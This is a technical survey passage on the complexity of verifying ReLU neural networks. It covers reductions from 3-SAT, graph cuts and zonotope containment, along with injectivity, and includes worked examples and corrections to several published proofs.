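- At (1, 0, 0), f = 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.
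- At (1, 1, 0), f = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, because the second clause is false.
- At (0.9, 0, 0), f = 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- At (½, ½, ½), f = 0.

If each clause contains three different variables and the formula is unsatisfiable, f never exceeds n/2 − 1 on the box. This leaves a wide gap below n/2, so a tiny change in f cannot decide the answer. The proof rounds each coordinate of an arbitrary input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If coordinate i moves by δᵢ, the absolute values before rounding add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the δᵢ. The rounded assignment must make some clause false. Before rounding, each literal of that clause equals the δ of its variable, so the clause's penalty is at least 1 minus those three δs. Subtracting this penalty from the sum of absolute values leaves at most n/2 − 1.

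The largest value of f is therefore n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it isn't. The output bound "f never exceeds n/2 − ½" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding output bounds is coNP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Verifying local robustness is just as hard. For a formula with at least three variables, a two-class classifier can score one class by f(x) and the other by the constant n/2 − ½. At the all-halves input, f is 0, so the classifier chooses the class with the constant score. It chooses that class for every input within distance ½, measured as the largest change in any coordinate, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

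### Other ways to simplify the network

Some of the hardness can come from the output conditions instead of the network. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard when every ReLU unit reads only one input. In their construction, the ReLU units only force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Each clause becomes a linear output that must be at least 1, and each variable's gadget has its own output that must be 0. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore gives a network with n + m outputs.

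To use fewer outputs, the journal version requires only that the outputs of the variables' gadgets sum to 0, and it places no restriction on the inputs. This is a mistake, because inputs of 0.5 and 1.5 give outputs of −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel. Restricting the inputs to between 0 and 1 repairs the proof, since no gadget can then output more than 0, so the outputs cannot cancel.

Sälzer and Lange also give a construction in which every weight and constant is −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers. This addresses the possible objection that trained networks rarely contain weights of exactly 1, −1 and ½. The construction requires six hidden layers, two inputs for every variable and 2n + 1 outputs, so this theorem can't be combined with the one about a single hidden layer. A designer can also still place the three values exactly where the proof requires them.

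### Robustness properties

Many robustness properties compare the outputs at two inputs, while the 3-SAT reduction asks about the output at one. Adrian Wurm, in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, connects the two kinds of question with a chain of reductions. He lists six problems as coNP-complete for ReLU networks, with distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate. Three are familiar from earlier sections: verification with linear constraints, local robustness (which he calls classification robustness) and the equivalence of two networks. The other three limit how much the output may change:

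- Standard robustness: every input within ε of x₀ has an output within δ of the output at x₀.
- Global standard robustness: the same holds around every point, not just x₀.
- Lipschitz robustness: for every input within ε of x₀, the output changes by at most L times as much as the input.

One step in the chain reduces equivalence to classification robustness. Two networks with one output each can be combined into a classifier with three scores: the first output minus the second, the second minus the first, and the constant 0. The constant is at least as high as the other scores at every input exactly when the two networks always agree. A method for checking robustness could therefore check equivalence, if it accepts an infinite radius.

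The chain starts with a new reduction from 3-SAT to global standard robustness, which needs neither a box of inputs nor extra outputs. It uses the function

clip(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. If v is the clipped value of an input, the network represents the variable by 2·max(0, v − ½) and its negation by 2·max(0, ½ − v). At least one of these is always 0. An input of ½ therefore makes the variable and its negation both false, whereas the older gadgets made both half true. Each clause outputs clip(s), and the network adds up the clauses.

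For the two-clause formula, the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) gives 0.8 for a, 0.6 for NOT b and 0 for every other literal. The clauses output 0.8 and 0.6, for a total of 1.4. The input (1, 0, 0.5) gives the maximum total of 2, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0. If a formula is satisfiable, the largest total over all real inputs is m. If it is not, every input makes some clause output exactly 0, so the total is at most m − 1. Since the smallest total is always 0, the formula is satisfiable exactly when two inputs have outputs that differ by more than m − ½. The drawback of this construction is its depth of six hidden layers.

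Wurm reuses the same network for Lipschitz robustness, but this step fails as printed. The reduction tests whether the output can change more than 2m − 1 times as fast as the input, starting from the point where every input is ½. Wurm assumes that the output rises at a steady rate from there to the corners of the box, but a clause with several true literals rises faster and reaches 1 before the corner. For the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula, raising all three inputs from ½ by a small t raises the output by 24t. This slope of 24 exceeds the limit of 15, so the test wrongly classifies the formula as satisfiable.

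Adding a ReLU unit that replaces the total T with max(0, T − (m − 1)) repairs the proof. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the new output is 0 everywhere, so its slope is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the output rises from 0 at the all-halves point to 1 at a corner only ½ away, so the slope somewhere is at least 2. Deciding whether L = 1 is enough therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable, so the problem does belong on the list.

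### Three hardness claims for one hidden layer

By 2021, three groups had published arguments that verification is NP-hard with a single hidden layer, if we count Katz and colleagues' network as having one after merging its purely linear steps. The third argument is in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), which is mainly about a method for bounding a network's worst output. In an appendix, they consider a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose inputs range over a box and whose output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. They note that maximizing this sum is an instance of sigmoidal programming, the problem of maximizing a sum of sigmoid-shaped functions over a convex set. Udell and Boyd (2014) showed in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that the general problem is NP-hard.

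A proof that verifying sigmoid networks is hard would have to translate a hard problem into a verification problem. Showing that verification is a special case of a hard problem is not enough, because special cases can be easy. For example, minimum cut is hard in general but easy when no edge has a negative weight.

The claim is still true, and the 3-SAT method proves it. A sigmoid unit with large weights behaves almost like a switch. Two such units per variable can add a large amount to the total when the input is near 0 or near 1, and one unit per clause can add a small amount when the literals sum to more than about 0.7. The total comes close to its highest conceivable value only if every input is nearly Boolean and every clause has a true literal.

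The three claims differ in more than the quality of their proofs. In this table, n is the number of variables in the formula.

| | Katz and colleagues, 2017 | Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018 | Sälzer and Lange, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | ReLU | Sigmoid | ReLU |
| Input set | Each input from 0 to 1 | Box around a given input | Each input from 0 to 1 |
| Outputs | n + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question | Can every output lie in its given range? | What is the largest output? | Can the output equal n/2? |
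| Weights | 1 and −1, with constants that depend on ε | No restriction | 1 and −1, with whole or half constants |
| Proof as printed | Fails, but has since been repaired | Runs in the wrong direction | Correct |

Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output in 2021. Froese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this case "was open so far", and their reference list does not include the 2021 paper. They credited Katz and colleagues with the case of one hidden layer and at least d + 1 outputs, where d is the number of inputs, and a 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues with the case of one output and any number of layers. Neither of those results covers one hidden layer with one output, and the sigmoid argument does not cover it either.

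Their theorem is about whether the output can equal n/2, while verification is usually about whether the output stays below a threshold. The difference is slight, because n/2 is the highest value that f can take on the box and a threshold can be placed in the gap below it. Verification was therefore already known to be hard for inputs between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues' result is new in the input sets it covers, since their proof from graph cuts works for every set that contains a small ball.

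A claim that "verification is NP-hard for one hidden layer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of unit, the input set, the number of outputs, the condition on them and the weights allowed. Hardness for one hidden layer carries over to deeper networks, because the extra layers can copy values, and hardness for one output carries over to many, because the extra outputs can be constant. But hardness for deeper networks or more outputs does not imply hardness for one hidden layer or one output. For example, Sälzer and Lange's theorem shows that it is NP-hard to bound the single output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU controller over a box of sensor readings, but a theorem that needs n + 1 outputs would leave open whether that task is easy.

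## Showing that a property is hard by encoding graph cuts

The 3-SAT reductions depend on the region the inputs come from. In Sälzer and Lange's network, for instance, the satisfying assignments give the largest output only because the inputs cannot leave the unit box. Such a proof leaves open whether verification is easier when the inputs fill a ball, a thin slab or the whole space. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) used a reduction from graph cuts to answer this question in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, a revised version of the paper behind the surjectivity results above. Their basic network has no constants and needs no gadgets to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, because a fractional input only mixes the values of several cuts.

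### The network of a graph

Take a graph with vertices 1 to n and a weight wᵢⱼ, positive or negative, on the edge between i and j. The network has one input xᵢ for each vertex and computes

f(x) = sum over all edges of wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ), each with output weight wᵢⱼ. A graph with m edges therefore gives a network with one hidden layer and 2m hidden units.

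An input of zeros and ones describes a cut, with the vertices at 1 in one group and the vertices at 0 in the other. At every such input, f is the total weight of the edges between the two groups, which is the weight of the cut.

Adding the same number to every input leaves f unchanged, since f depends only on the differences between inputs. Multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies f by that number. If all inputs are equal, f is 0, which is the weight of the division that puts every vertex in one group.

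### Slicing an input into cuts

For an input with other values, each threshold t defines a cut that puts vertex i in the first group if xᵢ > t. The edge between i and j crosses this cut exactly when t lies between xᵢ and xⱼ, a range of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Each edge therefore contributes its weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and f(x) is the integral of the cut weight over all thresholds.

As t rises, the cut changes only when t passes one of the inputs, so the total has finitely many terms. If the different input values in increasing order are v₁, v₂, …, vₖ, then

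f(x) = (v₂ − v₁)·W₁ + (v₃ − v₂)·W₂ + … + (vₖ − vₖ₋₁)·Wₖ₋₁,

where W₁ is the weight of the cut between the vertices above v₁ and the rest, W₂ is the weight of the cut between the vertices above v₂ and the rest, and so on.

Every multiplier in this sum is positive, so if f(x) is positive, at least one of the cut weights must be positive. Conversely, a cut of positive weight gives a 0-1 input with a positive output. The network therefore outputs a positive value for some input exactly when the graph has a cut of positive weight. Deciding whether a graph has such a cut is the Positive Cut problem.

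The argument also gives a way to find the cut. Given any input with a positive output, a program can sort the coordinates and try the cuts that the thresholds produce. There are at most n − 1 of these, and at least one must have positive weight. This procedure turns any counterexample from a verifier into a solution to the graph problem in little more time than it takes to sort the coordinates.

Froese and colleagues present the proof geometrically. The network is linear on each set of inputs whose coordinates have the same order from smallest to largest, and each such set is a cone whose edges correspond to cuts. For a complete graph on ten vertices, the network has 10! = 3,628,800 linear regions, but checking the 511 possible cuts is enough to decide whether the output is ever positive.

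### Two triangles

Suppose a triangle has weight 3 on the edge between vertices 1 and 2, and weight −2 on each of the other two edges. The network is

f(x) = 3|x₁ − x₂| − 2|x₁ − x₃| − 2|x₂ − x₃|.

A second triangle has −4 in place of each −2. Three vertices allow only three cuts:

| Vertex on its own | Input | Weights 3, −2, −2 | Weights 3, −4, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
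| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −4 | −8 |

The first network's output is positive at (1, 0, 0). The second has no positive cut, so its output is at most 0 for all real inputs.

For the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) to the first network, thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 separate vertex 3 from the others, and thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 separate vertex 1. The formula gives 0.3·(−4) + 0.4·1 = −0.8. Direct calculation gives the same value, 3·0.4 − 2·0.7 − 2·0.3 = −0.8.

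The second triangle is small enough for a separate proof. The distance from x₁ to x₂ is at most the distance from x₁ to x₃ plus the distance from x₃ to x₂. The two negative terms therefore total at least 4|x₁ − x₂| in size, which outweighs the 3|x₁ − x₂| term. For larger graphs, no one knows a general way to find proofs this short.

Of the two triangle networks, the first is surjective because it takes both positive and negative values, while the second is not surjective. In general, a cut network is surjective exactly when its graph has both a cut of positive weight and a cut of negative weight.

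### Max-Cut as the largest output on a box

The multipliers in the slicing formula add up to the largest input minus the smallest, which is at most 1 if every input lies between 0 and 1. The output then cannot exceed the weight of the maximum cut, counting the trivial division as a cut of weight 0. The 0-1 input for the maximum cut reaches this weight, so it is the largest output on the unit box. On a box whose sides all run from a to b, the largest output is b − a times this weight.

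*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a different proof for graphs whose edges all have weight 1. If all inputs but one are fixed, the output is a convex function of the remaining input, so moving that input to one end of its range does not lower the output. Doing this for each input in turn gives a point with all inputs equal to 0 or 1 and an output at least as high as the original. This argument fails when some weights are negative, because −|xᵢ − xⱼ| is not convex, but slicing works for any weights.

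For the ring of five vertices from the introduction, the network is

f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₅| + |x₅ − x₁|.

Its largest value on the unit box is 4, for example at (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The parity argument that ruled out a cut of weight 5 also has a version for the network. The five differences x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, …, x₅ − x₁ sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to the same amount as the negative ones. This gives

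f(x) = 2·(max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + … + max(0, x₅ − x₁)),

which needs only five hidden units and is an even number at every 0-1 input.

Some fractional inputs match the best cut's weight of 4, but none exceeds it. For example, the output at (1, 0, 1, 0, ½) is 4 because half of the thresholds put vertex 5 with vertices 1 and 3, the other half put it with 2 and 4, and both cuts have weight 4. The all-halves input, which made every formula look satisfiable in Katz and colleagues' construction, gives 0 here.

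Deciding whether f is at most k everywhere on the unit box is the same as deciding whether every cut has weight at most k, so it is coNP-complete. The problem is still coNP-complete when every edge has weight 1. In that case the network's weights are all 1 or −1 and it has no constant terms, so the hardness does not come from finely tuned numbers.

According to the encyclopedia article *Maximum cut*, Richard Karp showed that Max-Cut is hard on weighted graphs by reducing the partition problem to it. The partition problem asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The reduction creates a vertex for each number and joins every pair of vertices with an edge whose weight is the product of their numbers. If one group sums to A and the whole list sums to T, the cut between the two groups has weight A(T − A), which is T²/4 when the sums are equal and less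 otherwise. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the edge weights are 2, 3 and 6, and separating 3 from the other two gives a cut of weight 3 + 6 = 9, which is 6²/4.

### Positive Cut and Densest Cut

The Max-Cut result still restricts the input to a box, because it compares the output with a number k. Without the box, the choice of k would not matter, since if f is positive anywhere, scaling up the input makes f larger than any k. A proof that works without a box therefore has to compare the output with zero.

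If a graph has only positive weights, deciding whether it has a cut with weight above zero is trivial, because every edge belongs to such a cut. The hard instances need both positive and negative weights, and Froese and colleagues get them from a problem about ratios.

The density of a cut is the fraction of vertex pairs across the cut that are joined by an edge. If the two groups have a and b vertices and e edges run between them, the density is e/(ab). If the vertices are people and the edges are friendships, the densest cut maximizes the chance that a person picked at random from one group is friends with a person picked at random from the other. The Densest Cut problem asks whether some cut has density above a given fraction p/q. A 2010 paper by Bonsma and colleagues shows that this problem is NP-hard.

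To turn this into a question about positive cuts, join every pair of vertices and choose the weights as follows:

- If the pair was an edge of the original graph, its weight is q − p.
- If the pair was not an edge, its weight is −p.

Across a cut with groups of a and b vertices there are e edges and ab − e non-edges, so the cut weighs

(q − p)·e − p·(ab − e) = q·e − p·ab.

This is positive exactly when e/(ab) > p/q. Positive Cut is therefore NP-hard, and so is positivity for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no constants. (The published proof multiplies all the weights by q, which makes no difference to the signs.)

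In the five-vertex ring, the cut between {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5} has four edges out of six pairs, for a density of 2/3. This is the highest possible, since separating one vertex gives 2/4 and separating two neighbors gives 2/6. Testing whether any cut has density above 1/2 requires giving the five edges weight 1 and the five non-edges weight −1. The cut around {1, 3} then weighs 4 − 2 = 2, so the answer is yes. For density above 2/3, the edges have weight 1 and the non-edges have weight −2. The same cut and its rotations now weigh 4 − 4 = 0, as does the trivial division with all vertices on one side, and every other cut weighs less. The output of the resulting network, which has 20 hidden units, is therefore never positive.

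Because the threshold is zero, any approximation method that always found at least a fixed fraction of a network's largest output could be used to tell whether that output was positive. So no fast method can do this for all networks unless P = NP.

### Other input regions

Suppose that the set X of allowed inputs contains a small ball around a point z, and that the property to check is "the output never exceeds t on X". From a cut network f, build

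g(x) = f(x − z) + t.

This shifts the network so that its center is at z and adds t to the output. The shift changes only the constants of the hidden units, so g still has one hidden layer.

If f is positive at some input y, it is also positive at every positive multiple of y. Adding a small enough positive multiple of y to z gives a point inside the ball where g exceeds t. If f is never positive, g never exceeds t. The property therefore holds on X exactly when the graph has no positive cut.

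For the first triangle, let X be the ball of radius 0.01 around (5, 7, −2) and let t be 100. The shifted network is

g(x) = 3|x₁ − x₂ + 2| − 2|x₁ − x₃ − 7| − 2|x₂ − x₃ − 9| + 100.

The network outputs 100.005 at the input (5.005, 7, −2), which violates the bound. The bound would hold if the weights were −4 instead of −2. The construction uses the center of the ball but not its radius, so shrinking the input region never makes the problem easy.

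The argument also covers many flat regions. For example, a list of n probabilities must sum to 1, so the set of allowed lists contains no full-dimensional ball. But a cut network's output doesn't change when the same number is added to every input. Starting from the point where every probability is 1/n, we can slightly raise the inputs for one group of vertices and lower the rest to keep the sum at 1, and the output is still a positive multiple of the cut weight. For other flat regions, Froese and colleagues first project the input onto the region. Their theorem requires that a program can find the center of a ball inside the region in polynomial time, and that the ball's dimension grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover, for example, a region that is a line segment no matter how many inputs there are.

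The theorem does not apply to a finite set of inputs, because such a set contains no ball. Verification is still hard if the set consists of all 0-1 inputs, because the network's outputs on those inputs are the cut weights. If the set is a short explicit list, the property can be checked by running the network on each input.

The result extends to local robustness under Euclidean distance, which the earlier reductions left out. Assume that the edge weights are whole numbers, so that a positive cut weighs at least 1. Let a two-class classifier score one class by f(x − x₀) and the other by the constant ε/(2n), where n is the number of inputs. The constant is higher at x₀. If there is a positive cut, adding ε/n to each input in one of its groups raises f to at least ε/n, which changes the class. These changes sum to at most ε, so the new input is within ε of x₀ in both Euclidean distance and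 the largest change in any coordinate. If there is no positive cut, the class never changes. Checking local robustness is therefore coNP-hard at every radius under either distance.

Choosing a different shape for the input region is therefore unlikely to make the problem tractable. Froese and colleagues conclude that the helpful restrictions have to be on the network.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

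For cut networks with non-negative edge weights, it is easy to prove that the output never falls below a threshold but hard to prove that it never rises above one. The output f is a sum of convex terms |xᵢ − xⱼ| with non-negative weights, so f is convex.

The minimum of such a function is the solution of a linear program. Introduce an unknown yᵢⱼ for each edge and minimize the sum of wᵢⱼ·yᵢⱼ under the conditions

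yᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ − xⱼ and yᵢⱼ ≥ xⱼ − xᵢ.

Minimizing makes each yᵢⱼ with a positive weight equal to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The same conditions don't work for finding the maximum, because they put no upper limit on yᵢⱼ.

Without further conditions, the minimum of f is 0, reached when all inputs are equal. The problem becomes nontrivial when one vertex s is fixed at 1, another vertex t is fixed at 0, and the other inputs range from 0 to 1. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then separates s from t. By the slicing formula, f(x) is an average of the weights of cuts that separate s from t, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of these weights. The minimum of the network is therefore the weight of the minimum s-t cut.

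In the five-vertex ring, let s = 1 and t = 3. The network's minimum output is 2, for example at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The flow of 2 from the introduction proves that the output can't be lower. The maximum over the same inputs is 4, the weight of a maximum cut, at (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

| Question about f | All weights non-negative | Weights of both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest output with xₛ = 1, xₜ = 0 and the rest between 0 and 1 | Minimum s-t cut, in P | NP-hard |
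| Largest output on the unit box | Max-Cut, NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Is the output positive anywhere? | Yes, if any edge has positive weight | Positive Cut, NP-complete |

The same contrast appears in any one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose output weights are all non-negative. If such a network estimates a temperature from sensor readings in a box, a linear program can quickly find its lowest possible estimate, but finding the highest is NP-hard in general. If the output weights are all negative or zero, the highest estimate can be found quickly and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. If both signs occur, both tasks can be hard. The signs of the output weights are therefore worth checking before deciding that a bound is too hard to prove.

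### Positivity as a question about zonotopes

A zonotope is a shape formed by adding line segments. Given vectors g₁, …, gₖ, called generators, it consists of every point λ₁g₁ + … + λₖgₖ in which each λ is between 0 and 1. Two non-parallel generators give a parallelogram, and three can give a slanted box.

To find how far a zonotope extends in a direction x, choose the point z that makes x·z as large as possible. Each λ can be chosen separately, so the best choice is 1 if x·gᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The largest value is

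max(0, g₁·x) + … + max(0, gₖ·x),

which is exactly the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without constants whose output weights are all 1.

A general network of this kind also has negative output weights. Rescaling makes every output weight 1 or −1. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope whose generators are the weight lists of the hidden units with output weight 1, and let Z⁻ be the zonotope for the units with output weight −1. Then f(x) is the extent of Z⁺ in direction x minus that of Z⁻.

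If f(x) is positive for some x, then Z⁺ extends farther than Z⁻ in that direction, so some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻. Conversely, if a point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, some plane separates the point from Z⁻, because zonotopes are convex, and f is positive in the direction perpendicular to that plane. So f is positive somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. (The printed proof by Froese and colleagues treats the direction x as the point outside Z⁻, which it need not be. The point that lies outside is the one where Z⁺ extends farthest in direction x.)

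In both triangles, the edge of weight 3 makes Z⁺ the line segment from (−3, 3, 0) to (3, −3, 0). In the first triangle, the edges of weight −2 make Z⁻ a parallelogram with corners at (2, −2, 0), (−2, 2, 0), (2, 2, −4) and (−2, −2, 4). The segment runs along one diagonal of the parallelogram and sticks out at both ends. In the second triangle, the corners on that diagonal are (4, −4, 0) and (−4, 4, 0), so the segment fits inside.

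Zonotope containment comes up in robotics and control. To show that a machine stays within certain limits, an engineer can compute the set of states it could reach in one step and check that this set lies inside the current one. Programs often store such sets as zonotopes.

### The earlier proof by Kulmburg and Althoff

*On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) proved that deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-complete. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier result already implies their theorem on the hardness of positivity, and present their own cut reduction as more direct.

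Checking whether a single point lies in a zonotope is a linear program, since it only requires finding suitable values of λ. A point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one is therefore a certificate that containment fails, which puts the problem in coNP. The hardness proof takes longer:

1. It starts from a slanted box in n dimensions, defined by the conditions −1 ≤ vᵢ·x ≤ 1 for n vectors vᵢ. Finding the largest value of |x₁| + … + |xₙ| on such a box is NP-hard, by a result from 1990.
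2. This value is 1 divided by r, where r is half the side length of the largest cube, centered at the origin, that fits inside the shape with corners v₁, −v₁, …, vₙ, −vₙ.
3. That shape is usually not a zonotope. Kulmburg and Althoff add one dimension, raise all 2n corners to a small height α and use the raised vectors as the generators of a zonotope. Near its lowest point, this zonotope is a cone whose cross-section at height α is the original shape.
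4. If α is small enough, the largest cube centered in the zonotope touches the boundary inside this cone. The size of the cube then gives r by a simple formula.

Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is therefore hard even when the inner one is a cube. For networks, this means that positivity is hard even when each unit with a positive output weight takes only one input. The cut reduction produces a different special case, in which every generator has only two non-zero entries, equal in size and opposite in sign, so the two proofs show hardness for different kinds of network.

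Containment would be easy to check with a list of the outer zonotope's flat faces, by measuring how far the inner zonotope extends toward each one. But a zonotope with m generators in d dimensions can have 2·C(m, d − 1) of these faces, where C(m, d − 1) is the number of ways to choose d − 1 of the m generators. With 20 generators in 10 dimensions, this is 335,920 faces. When Kulmburg and Althoff tested zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions, their face-listing program failed above 10 dimensions, where it would have needed about 800 gigabytes of memory.

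They also give polynomial-time algorithms for when either zonotope has a fixed number of generators. So for a network without constants, positivity is easy to check if only a few hidden units have positive output weights, or only a few have negative ones. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time when the number of dimensions, which corresponds to the number of network inputs, is fixed.

For larger cases, Kulmburg and Althoff suggest running two incomplete methods side by side. One is a fast test that can confirm containment but sometimes misses it, and the other searches for a point in the inner set that lies outside the outer one. In their experiments, the fast test did better when containment held, and the search did better when it didn't.

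### Approximate containment

*Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) analyzes a fast method for estimating how much the outer shape would have to grow to contain the inner one. When the method tests whether an ellipsoid contains a zonotope, the true factor is always at least √(2/π), or about 80%, of the estimate. In one example, the estimate is 3.89 and the true factor is about 3.67. When both shapes are zonotopes, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of generators.

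*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with an error that depends only on the number of dimensions d. Its randomized polynomial-time algorithm either finds a point of the inner zonotope outside the outer shape or reports that the inner zonotope would fit if the outer shape grew by a factor of order √(d/log d). The report can be wrong, but repeated runs make this as unlikely as desired.

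The difficulty is that the inner zonotope may stick out in only one direction, which the algorithm does not know. Each run therefore looks for points that are far out in many directions:

1. Change coordinates so that the zonotope is not much longer in one direction than in another.
2. Pick a random direction and build a point of the zonotope from all its generators, using more of those that line up well with the direction, up to their full length.
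3. Shorten the generators that lined up best, adjust the coordinates and repeat from step 2. About log log d rounds are enough.

For any fixed direction, each run produces a point far enough in that direction with probability at least about 1/(d log⁴ d), so a polynomial number of runs will very probably produce one.

For a cut network, let P be the total of the positive weights across a cut and N the total size of the negative ones, so that the cut is positive when P > N. The guarantee then means that the algorithm very probably finds a positive cut if some cut has P larger than N by a factor of order √(d/log d). With 1,000 dimensions this factor is about 12, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If P is only slightly larger than N in the best cut, the algorithm may find nothing, so it doesn't decide positivity.

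Eisenbrand and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of this factor if its only access to the outer shape is through a polynomial number of queries that test whether a given point lies inside it. This limit does not apply to algorithms that read the outer zonotope's generators, but Eisenbrand and colleagues know of no better factor for two general zonotopes given by their generators. A much better factor is known for cut networks, because finding the cut with the largest ratio of P to N is a form of the sparsest cut problem. Algorithms that use the edge weights directly come within a factor that grows only slightly faster than √(log n), where n is the number of vertices.

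## Injectivity and the Lipschitz constant

Cut-like problems also explain why it is hard to check injectivity (different inputs always give different outputs) and to compute the Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input). Whether a ReLU layer is injective depends on cuts in a directed graph, whose edges each have a direction. For some networks, the Lipschitz constant equals the weight of a maximum cut.

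### What injectivity is for

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image or a sound. Finding the code behind a given image means running the model backwards, which gives a single answer only if the model is injective. Inverse problems also require injectivity, because if two different objects produce the same scanner readings, no method can tell from the readings which one was scanned. Froese and colleagues also mention likelihood estimation, which calculates how probable a given output is under a model.

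ReLU units can destroy injectivity because a unit outputs 0 for every z ≤ 0. The smallest injective layer has one input and the two units max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Adding their outputs gives |x|, which is not injective. The criterion and the algorithm below therefore apply to the list of the units' outputs, before an output layer combines them.

### The rank criterion

Puthawala et al. (2022) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, in every full-dimensional linear region, d of the active units have linearly independent weight vectors, meaning that none of the d vectors is a linear combination of the others.

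If the rank is below d in some region, some direction is perpendicular to the weight vectors of all the units that are on. Moving the input slightly in that direction changes no output, so the layer is not injective.

For the converse, suppose x and x′ give the same outputs, and take the region that contains the point halfway between them. If a unit is on there, its z is positive at the midpoint. That value is the average of its z at x and its z at x′, so z is positive at one of the two inputs at least. The unit's outputs at x and x′ are equal, so z must be positive and equal at both. The difference x − x′ is therefore perpendicular to the weight list of every unit that is on at the midpoint. If those lists have rank d, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and x = x′. (If the midpoint lies on a boundary, any neighboring region will do.)

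This argument works with or without constants. Froese and colleagues assume there are none and cite Puthawala and colleagues for the claim that this loses no generality. But simply deleting a layer's constants can change whether it is injective. A layer with units max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1) is not injective, because both units output 0 for every x between −1 and 1, but it becomes injective when the constants are deleted.

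The criterion also implies that an injective layer with d inputs has at least 2d units, so a layer with 100 inputs and 150 units cannot be injective. Far from the origin, the weights matter more than the constants, so a unit that is on in one direction is off in the opposite direction. Each direction needs at least d units that are on, and these two sets of units do not overlap.

The earlier certificate, which uses two activation patterns, puts the problem in coNP. With the rank criterion, one pattern is enough. The next question is whether the problem is also coNP-hard.

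### Cuts without directed cycles

Froese and colleagues answered this question in 2024 with a reduction from a graph problem called Acyclic 2-Disconnection. Given a directed graph, the problem asks whether there is a set of arcs that contains no directed cycle and whose removal splits the graph into separate pieces. (The directions of the remaining arcs don't matter for whether two vertices are connected.)

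We can also state the problem in terms of cuts, as deciding whether the vertices can be divided into two groups so that the arcs between the groups, in both directions, contain no directed cycle. Removing these arcs separates the groups, and every one of them must be removed to do so.

The layer has an input xᵢ for each vertex i from 1 to n − 1, and the last vertex's value, xₙ, is fixed at 0. Each arc from i to j becomes the unit max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). If xₙ were also an input, adding the same number to every input would leave all the outputs unchanged, so no such layer would be injective.

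It helps to think of xᵢ as the height of vertex i. A unit is on if its arc points downward and off if its arc points upward. The removed arcs correspond to the units that are off, for the following reasons:

- Arcs that all point upward cannot form a directed cycle. Conversely, for any set of arcs without a directed cycle, there are heights at which all of them point upward. Other arcs may point upward too, but that only removes more of the graph.
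- Each unit that is on gives the height difference between two vertices. If the remaining arcs connect all the vertices, these differences determine every height, because vertex n is at 0. The rank is then n − 1, the number of inputs.
- If the remaining arcs leave a piece that does not contain vertex n, moving that whole piece up or down slightly changes no output.

The layer therefore fails to be injective exactly when the graph has a suitable set of arcs.

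Take the directed cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. With x₃ = 0, its three units are

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₁).

Separating vertex 1 from the other two removes the arcs 3 → 1 and 1 → 2, which form a path and not a cycle, so the layer is not injective. Both removed arcs point upward when 0 < x₁ < x₂, and the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 3) both give the outputs (0, 3, 0). The layer also has only three units, and an injective layer with two inputs needs at least four.

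Now take a path in which arcs run both ways between 1 and 2 and both ways between 2 and 3. Its units are

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂).

Every division of the three vertices separates 1 from 2 or 2 from 3, and the two arcs between each of these pairs form a directed cycle. The layer is therefore injective. For example, if the outputs are (0, 2, 3, 0), then x₂ = 3 and x₁ is 2 lower, so the input was (1, 3).

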